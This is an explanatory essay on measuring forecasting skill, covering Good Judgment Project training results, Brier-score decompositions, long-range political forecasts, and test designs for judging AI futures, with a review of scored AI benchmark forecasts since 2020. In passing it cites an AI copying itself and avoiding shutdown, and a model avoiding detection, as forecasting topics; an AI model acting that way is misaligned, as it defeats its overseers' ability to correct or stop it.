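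Over the two years, participants could forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. The project paid people for taking part, regardless of accuracy, but showed them their scores and ranked the leaders. It used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so a constant forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it would get on a 0-to-1 scale. It also averaged scores over every day a question was open, carrying old forecasts forward until people changed them.

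Among people working alone, those with probability training scored 10% better than the untrained in the first year (0.38 compared with 0.42, where lower is better), 12% better in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the start and end of each season, which lasted eight to eleven months. However, people could reread the material during the season, and those who returned the next year got the new version, so the trials can't show whether one hour of training would still help several years later.

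Working in a team also helped. In the second year, untrained individuals scored 0.39 in the middle weeks of a question, trained individuals 0.36, untrained teams 0.32 and trained teams 0.28. Team members shared news articles and questioned each other's reasoning.

### Practice, or just paying attention

People who had already spent a year in the tournament did not do significantly better than newcomers, as they should have if forecasters learn from results. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained returners both averaged 0.39. In the third, the returners were slightly worse, at 0.36 compared with 0.33. This comparison is a little unfair to the returners because the project had moved its best performers into separate teams, but those performers were only about 2% of the participants.

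People who made more forecasts per question, which the project's researchers called "targeted practice", were more accurate. But revising a forecast before the outcome is known is only part of practice, and it can improve accuracy for reasons other than skill. Someone who revises an October forecast about Berlusconi in December has read two more months of news. People who revise often are also scored on an outdated forecast for fewer days. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to revise, so the keenest or most able forecasters may have revised more.

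Both trained and untrained forecasters improved during each season. They could have been learning, or the questions could have become easier, as they usually do when their deadlines approach. If people had mostly been gaining skill, we would expect returning forecasters to have kept more of an advantage over newcomers.

The benefit of training is easier to interpret because the project assigned it at random. Trained and untrained people made almost the same number of forecasts overall. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after accounting for when people first answered and how often they revised. Training may have worked partly by encouraging people to revise more, but the evidence for that was significant in only two of the four years.

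The hour of instruction did more measurable good than a year of ordinary participation, much as explaining a task in the laboratory experiments helped people more than showing them further results. This doesn't mean that feedback is useless, since participants answered only 65 questions on average in the second year, and nobody used the results to design exercises for each person's weaknesses. The researchers said they could not test deliberate practice.

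### What training changes in a forecast

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament's data to investigate why training helps. They explain their three terms with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows only that the coin is fair should always say 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of about 0.19 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Three changes would affect that score:

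- Information improves it. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, for an expected score of 0.125.
- Bias makes it worse. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36%, for a score of 0.20.
- Noise also makes it worse. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but the answers will have nothing to do with the outcome, and the score will be 0.25.

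In the tournament, nobody could observe what each forecaster had seen. Satopää and colleagues therefore imagined that all the evidence for and against an event adds up to a hidden total, T, and that the event happens if T is above zero. Each forecaster has their own reading of the evidence, R. Then:

bias = average of R − average of T

information = covariance of R and T

noise = variance of R − covariance of R and T

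Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. One event can't separate the three components, but many events can. The researchers used yes-or-no questions that were open for up to 180 days, and concentrated on forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. They then estimated how much each component contributed to the improvement in Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score:

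| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals instead of untrained ones | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams instead of trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training improved individuals' forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, although the project had designed it to reduce bias. This is less surprising given that the model counts overconfidence as noise and defines bias as consistently overestimating or underestimating the chance that something will change. The result is consistent with Mellers and colleagues' earlier finding that training made people less overconfident.

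Training didn't give individuals any more information about what would happen. Averaging several people's forecasts may provide some of the same benefit without training anyone, since Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that it also works almost entirely by reducing noise. For transformative AI, the training results suggest that similar training might stop a forecaster from saying 20% one week and 60% the next for no good reason. They give much less reason to expect the forecaster to know which number was closer to the truth.

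### Learning and selection

In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the project's success to training, teamwork, better ways of combining forecasts, and putting the most accurate people together in elite teams. The elite teams produced the best scores, but they are the weakest evidence that people can learn to forecast.

After the first year, the project took the 60 best performers, about 2% of the participants, named them superforecasters and put them in five teams. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. Instead, in the second year they scored 0.19 in the middle weeks of a question, compared with 0.28 for trained ordinary teams (lower scores are better). *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that superforecasters avoided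 the expected decline two years in a row.

That is strong evidence that some people forecast better than others for reasons other than luck, but it doesn't show how they became better. The superforecasters had talented teammates and worked much harder, revising often enough to average 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. To separate these causes, the project would have had to leave a random half of its top performers where they were.

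The best forecasters also tended to be good at reasoning and spotting patterns, open-minded, and knowledgeable about world politics. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), they regarded forecasting as a skill that requires deliberate practice. They may be right, but people already good at something are also more likely to enjoy working at it.

Selection could have affected the training results too, since the four-year analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions. If training had driven away weaker forecasters, the results would overstate its benefit. Dropout is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because only 7% of participants dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second.

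### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Nobody in these trials had to forecast decades ahead. Records of long-range forecasts are also scarce, partly because, as Open Philanthropy notes, many old forecasts are too imprecise to score. But in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked a few people to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last outcomes became known in 2022. The questions covered slow-moving developments, namely whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

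| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Increase in Brier score per extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Tetlock and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every country the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, experts beat both rules by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, while non-experts mostly beat them by smaller margins. On borders, both groups beat the second rule, but experts had no advantage over non-experts.

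Forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons, and error grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. But fading skill does not explain all of this decline. Over five years almost no country on the nuclear list changed status, so anyone who gave low probabilities scored well. Error under the rule based on actual frequencies would have risen from about 0.02 at five years to 0.10 at 25, more steeply than the forecasters' own. Compared with that rule, the forecasters did not get worse at nuclear questions as the horizon lengthened.

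This result contradicts the claim that long-range political forecasting is impossible, but it depends on very few people and events. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics on which forecasters had a fair chance. Experts could look for weapons programmes, which are visible signs of a known process. They could not have practised on earlier 25-year forecasts, so their advantage presumably came from knowledge of the subject.

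One part of long-range forecasting can be checked at once. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% annual risk of nuclear war compounds to about 63% over a century. Most people who gave at least a 10% chance of nuclear war over five years raised their estimates too little for 10 and 25 years, though the nuclear experts came closest to the compounding formula. A teacher could correct this mistake without waiting for any outcome, but forecasters can't use the formula to find the right annual risk.

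The 1997 participants also forecast nuclear war itself. Nuclear experts gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years, compared with 18% among the other participants, and scored better because it didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others (lower is better). Forecasters who give AI catastrophe a lower probability would likewise score better for as long as none occurred.

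### How far the training carried

Training did carry over to some extent, so general advice about probability can evidently help with many unfamiliar subjects. Nobody taught the volunteers about the particular events they would face, and the questions included the Syrian civil war, bond yields, Ebola and Arctic sea ice. The result is more encouraging than Keren's finding that weather forecasters were no better calibrated than students on general knowledge.

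Still, most questions asked whether something would change by a fixed date, usually within months, and someone could then look up the answer. In the sample that Satopää and colleagues analysed, change happened about 19% of the time. Noise reduction helped trained teams more at 30 to 60 days before the outcome than in the last month, so the benefit didn't simply disappear with more time to go. But two months is very short compared with the decades that many AI forecasts cover.

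Comparison classes may be the most useful part of the training and also the hardest to apply to transformative AI. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Comparison classes were the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy, and the advice on politics made no detectable difference. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so perhaps comparison classes were just easier to find for easier questions. Somebody forecasting a change of government can look at hundreds of earlier ones, but Karnofsky counted only two earlier transitions comparable to transformative AI. Forecasters can find more cases for parts of the question, such as how long factories take to adopt a new machine, but they still have to judge whether AI will follow the same pattern.

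Discussion may also achieve less when there is no outcome to settle an argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months. Neither group materially changed the other's views, and the specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

Good habits can also lead to a bad score on a single event. In September 2011 the tournament included a question on whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, in line with how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer.

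Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Over 199 questions, starting from past frequencies more than made up for such losses. A forecaster of transformative AI may get only one result, so there would be no other scores to offset a bad one.

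## Designing tests that would show skill at judging AI futures

The Good Judgment Project could rank its forecasters because its questions resolved quickly, but nobody can yet check a forecast of how AI will have changed society by 2050. To find people with good judgment about AI's future, researchers need a task that people can do now, that can be scored, and that requires the same judgment. Psychologists found a task like this for chess in the 1940s.

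### De Groot's chess positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess players a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move (described in Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016). *The Grounded Expertise Components Approach*, a paper on cryptic crosswords, adds that he also showed players a board briefly and asked them to recall it. Choosing a move stood in for playing a game, and recalling the board tested perception and memory.

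In 1991 Ericsson and Jacqui Smith developed this into a general method, the expert-performance approach. Researchers start with a representative task, which captures the essence of a field's work and separates better performers from worse ones, and reproduce it under controlled conditions. According to *Esports*, they then study how the best performers do the task, for example by tracking their eyes or recording what they say, and finally use practice histories and training experiments to study how those performers acquired the skill.

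A test of skill has to put everyone in the same situations. *Uncovering mechanisms in video game research* illustrates this with the game Space Fortress. A player's first few actions determine which problems come next, so two players' total scores aren't comparable. Researchers can instead pick moments from the game and ask every player what they would do next. AI experts who publish predictions on topics and dates they chose themselves are also hard to compare, because they have answered different questions.

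A representative task for AI futures would need:

- the same questions for everyone, asked at the same time and with the same background information;
- answers that somebody can check within a few years, or that the researchers already know and the participants don't;
- questions on which a simple rule, such as extending a trend, does worse than good judgment;
- enough independent questions to tell skill from luck;
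- some evidence that people who do well on the task also do well on the long-run questions.

The last requirement is easy to meet in chess, because a player who keeps choosing good moves will win. In *Domain General Models of Expertise*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) say that choosing moves may be the only type of task needed to measure chess skill, but that other fields need more than one. Judging AI futures is probably one of those fields, since it involves technology, companies and governments.

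### Questions that resolve soon, and how many a test needs

Proxy questions resolve soon and stand in for a later outcome. They measure how well someone forecasts AI over months or a few years. But people can score well by extending a trend line or copying the average forecast on a public website. Researchers can detect this by scoring the trend line and the average on the same questions. It is harder to detect someone who always expects fast progress and happens to take the test in a fast year.

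Luck matters a great deal because good and mediocre forecasters get similar scores. Suppose that every event on a test has a true chance of 70%, and that one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are:

saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

saying 60%: 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

The better forecaster is ahead by 0.01 per question on average. On any single question, though, that forecaster gains 0.07 on the other if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.092 / √n. For the expected lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, we need:

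n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

Even with 340 questions, the better forecaster has only about a 50% chance of passing the threshold, because luck is as likely to shrink the lead as to widen it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many questions.

Questions about AI are also correlated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. If each pair of 100 questions has a correlation of 0.2, the set is equivalent to about five independent questions (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8). Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only five.

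Suppose a test has 100 such questions a year, and each year's surprises are independent of the last. If one forecaster is exactly right about the 70% and the other is always too low, the time needed to reach two standard errors depends on the size of the error:

| The other forecaster says | Independent questions needed | Years of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 336 | 70 |
| 50% | 84 | 17 |
| 40% | 37 | 8 |

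These figures apply to a forecaster who always errs in the same direction. If someone's forecasts are too high on some questions and too low on others, a year of unexpectedly fast progress improves some of their scores and worsens others, so the test needs fewer questions. But many disagreements about AI are between people who consistently expect fast progress and those who consistently expect slow progress, and one year's results are weak evidence of which of them has better judgment.

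Test designers can improve a test more by choosing questions whose outcomes have different causes than by adding questions. Chip production, court rulings and hospitals' use of AI are less likely to all surprise forecasters in the same direction than twenty benchmark scores are. Questions about past technologies, whose outcomes are already known, could provide further independent cases.

### Linking a near event to a later one

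Scores on proxy questions don't show what a forecaster thinks the near events mean for the long run. Researchers can find out with conditional questions, which ask for the chance of a later outcome if some near event happens and if it doesn't. The answers should fit together:

chance of the later outcome = chance of the near event × chance of the later outcome if it happens + chance of no near event × chance of the later outcome without it

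For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used such questions in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The median forecast went from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

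One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The two groups also mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about research on making AI follow human intentions, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

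Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of how informative the better questions were. In the first, a concerned participant starts with a forecast of 25%. If a near-term event with a 20% chance happened, the forecast would fall to 6.2%, and if it didn't, the forecast would rise to 29.7%. In the second, a sceptic starts at 1%, and the event again has a 20% chance. The sceptic would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't.

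Suppose it were the same event for both people. If it happened, the gap between them would fall from 24 points to about 3, but otherwise it would grow to about 29. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still 24 points. Whatever the numbers, each person's two conditional forecasts must have a weighted average equal to their original forecast, so two people who agree on the chance of the near event can't expect its outcome to bring them closer on average. They can expect that only if they also disagree about how likely the event is.

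Conditional questions measure what evidence would change someone's mind and whether their probabilities are consistent. A person with no skill can pass the consistency check by choosing two conditional probabilities whose weighted average equals their overall forecast. By 2030 researchers will be able to check whether the near-term events happened and whether participants revised their views as they had predicted, but not whether those revisions were right. Participants might also revise their views only because their colleagues did. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds, though Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect new information than social pressure.

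Interviews can help researchers find better questions. *Conditional Trees* used interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to develop 75 questions. On average, those resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative about human extinction from AI as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But this figure is based on how far eight superforecasters said they would change their forecasts, so it depends on their judgment of what the evidence means.

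A related method is to ask for forecasts under several scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that asked about risks under different assumptions about AI progress, partly to estimate how much danger fast progress would add. As with METR's pilot survey, nobody can score the forecasts for scenarios that don't come true.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

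Engineers and scientists also need expert judgment on things they can't observe, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to test the experts. They answer seed questions from their field before they answer the target questions. The researchers already know the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them.

For each seed question, the expert gives three values, and the truth should fall below them with a chance of 5%, 50% and 95%. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the middle ranges, and one above the highest. The model combines two scores:

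- Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck.
- Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

The product of the two scores sets each expert's weight on the target questions, and experts with very low statistical accuracy usually get no weight.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a seed question, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, but combining their full ranges, with or without weights, gave a result close to 200.

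In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of individual experts across 33 studies were statistically accurate. To test whether weighting experts by performance helps, researchers can calculate the weights from 80% of the seed questions and try them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) and found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and his co-authors later found the same in 42 of 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The performance-weighted combinations were somewhat less statistically accurate on the new questions, but made up for it by being more informative.

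Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random between the members of each panel. The real experts differed in performance far more than the shuffled ones, so luck alone can't explain why some did better. This is good evidence that people who do well on some questions in their field also do well on similar ones. But the researchers tested the weights on other seed questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely test the weights on the target questions, because the answers seldom become known.

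Seed questions for AI could cover unpublished test results, chip shipments or companies' spending. An expert could do well on these by remembering figures or following the industry closely, and then get a large say in forecasting how governments would respond to mass unemployment. Experts would gain less by giving very wide ranges, because that lowers informativeness.

The choice of seed questions can also unintentionally affect the result. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that related seed questions can make well-calibrated experts score badly, because one surprise shared across questions can count against them many times. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. For three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions held as much information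 as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Researchers who model AI risks already rely heavily on expert estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. It also leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate, for example, how much a language model would help with one step of a cyberattack. Seed questions about attacks that security teams have already measured could help answer this.

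### Predicting what other forecasters will say

If a question won't be answered for decades, researchers can score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, they divide forecasters with strong records into separate panels and reward each person for predicting the other panel's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other panel to get close to the truth does best by trying to work out the truth too.

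Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group that could win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used people's full forecast ranges, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the lottery group.

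Trying to match good forecasters evidently motivates people about as well as trying to be right. But the superforecasters were good at the questions used in the trial (their own median was −0.87), and nobody knows whether any panel is good at forecasting AI in 2060. Reciprocal scoring measures how well someone can predict a panel's opinion, so it rewards them for predicting the panel's mistakes too.

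Karger and colleagues give an example of how people could pass a test without doing the work. Three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They can win by all saying zero, all repeating the result of a quick search, or all doing serious modelling. The researchers argue that everyone will do the modelling if they know that at least one person always does and believe that careful people will reach the same answer.

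That second condition is doubtful for AI. After eight weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups were still at 20% and 0.12%, so a forecaster's best answer would depend almost entirely on which group was on the other panel. A forecaster with an unusual but correct argument would also score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. However, a large team doesn't help if everyone reads the argument and rejects it.

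Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human survival. They argue it would be worthwhile even if the gains were modest and applied only to the next one to five years.

### Letting a panel decide what happened

Organisers can also ask people to predict how a panel will vote after the events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

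In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panellists will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. The institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

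The two numbers can differ even for a careful forecaster. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The vote share they should expect is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

Another person might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 26% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 26%, even though they disagree completely about the chance of rapid progress.

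The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, which can be counted even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Such disagreement would make a direct forecast impossible to score. But the score partly measures knowledge of the panel, so someone who knows how panellists think could do well without knowing much about AI. Panellists could also vote for whatever they had predicted. Organisers could avoid this by having people who made no forecasts do the voting, and could ask for each forecaster's own probability as well as the expected vote.

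### Checks that need no outcome

Researchers can detect some poor judgment without any outcome or panel. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, discuss three such checks: whether people give similar answers to similar cases (consistency), give different answers to different cases (discrimination), and follow the rules of probability (coherence). They cite a study in which 27 doctors estimated the chance of heart failure for a series of patients, five of whom appeared twice. In 13% of these repeats, a doctor's two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart.

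Results on such checks have some connection with accuracy. In Mellers and colleagues' surveys, superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and students on all three. Other researchers improved the accuracy of combined forecasts by more than 30% by giving more weight to coherent people. But Mellers and colleagues report that most studies have found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy.

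The checks have already caught mistakes in estimates of AI risk. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. One expert seems to have ignored the starting value for a risk and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same estimate whichever test an AI had passed, although an AI that passes a harder test should be more helpful to attackers.

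The researchers also checked whether experts further from the group's consensus reported more uncertainty. They did not treat this as a measure of accuracy, and it would be a poor one. A mediocre expert can do well by staying close to the consensus and giving a narrow range, while an expert who has good grounds for confidently disagreeing will do badly.

Coherence is even easier to fake, because anyone can use a spreadsheet to make their probabilities add up, and Larrick and Feiler's astrologer was perfectly consistent. These checks are more useful for finding careless forecasters than for ranking careful ones. Two people could put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% and 0.1% and both pass every check.

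## The scored record of AI forecasts since 2020

Only outcomes can show which careful forecasters are accurate, and outcomes in AI now come quickly. Companies release new models every few months, testers score them, and revenue figures follow. Someone who started forecasting AI in 2020 could have compared hundreds of forecasts with results by now. If making these comparisons works as practice, the same forecasters should now be more accurate on equally hard questions than they were when they started.

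### An early contest on benchmarks

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began a contest to forecast AI's scores on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress and had thought scores as high as the actual ones very unlikely. Superforecasters at Hypermind, a forecasting company, were furthest off. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

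By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters went on underestimating progress. Everyone could see the first year's results, so seeing them was evidently not enough to correct the mistake. The researchers may have understood why scores had jumped and seen that the causes would persist, or they may have simply raised every forecast, which would also have improved their calibration because progress stayed fast. Two years of results on a few benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations.

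### What people expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued without changing each other's minds, also included questions about nearer-term events. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. One group had 89 members and the other had 80, but the Forecasting Research Institute's posts are inconsistent about whether the experts or the superforecasters were the larger group. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

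Four of the AI results were much better than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
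| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single surprise, which would favour the experts' forecasts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

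Experts on climate technology also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. These were mostly different experts from the ones who forecast AI, but the pattern would fit with specialists tending to be optimistic about technology in their own field, and AI happening to be the field where optimism made forecasts more accurate.

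Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities that carried on as before. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The participants knew a good deal more than the public, but someone could have matched their accuracy by extending the current trend.

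### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The tournament's organisers hoped the resolved questions would show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on those questions with the probabilities that person gave to catastrophes by 2100, such as human extinction from AI. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ systematically in their views about long-run risk.

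This result is easy to overstate. Measured accuracy is partly luck, especially when only 38 questions have resolved, and luck weakens any correlation. If people's long-run beliefs are measured without error, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If reliability and the true correlation were both 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.16. With 169 people, chance alone fairly often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

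The accuracy scores covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still have an ordinary score because of poor forecasts about hydrogen. People's long-run views also depend on questions that no 2025 benchmark could settle, such as whether humans can control an AI much more capable than they are.

Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to get embarrassing feedback. The first finding could also have an innocent explanation, since a person can consistently expect ordinary progress for three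 years and disaster in fifty. Either way, the worried participants had made few unusual short-range forecasts, so the early results could hardly prove them right or wrong.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

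### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, an online publication, attracted a very different group. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results and describes the respondents as mostly junior. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

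Their median forecasts on benchmarks were good:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
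| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, the ranges contained it about 80% of the time on average, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to about 25% while people were still answering. The median forecast was about 30% too low among those who answered before that and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right. The Epoch analyst who wrote the review had forecast in May that the score would clearly pass 50%, and partly blames an overreaction to o3 for that forecast.

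Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained the right answer. Part of the trouble was the starting figure of $4.7 billion printed in the survey, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. We can split the error into two parts:

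result / forecast = (true start / printed start) × (actual growth / expected growth)

30.4 / 16 ≈ (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The out-of-date figure and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. A forecaster who looked only at the total error might decide to expect faster growth in future, and overlook the need to check the date of the data.

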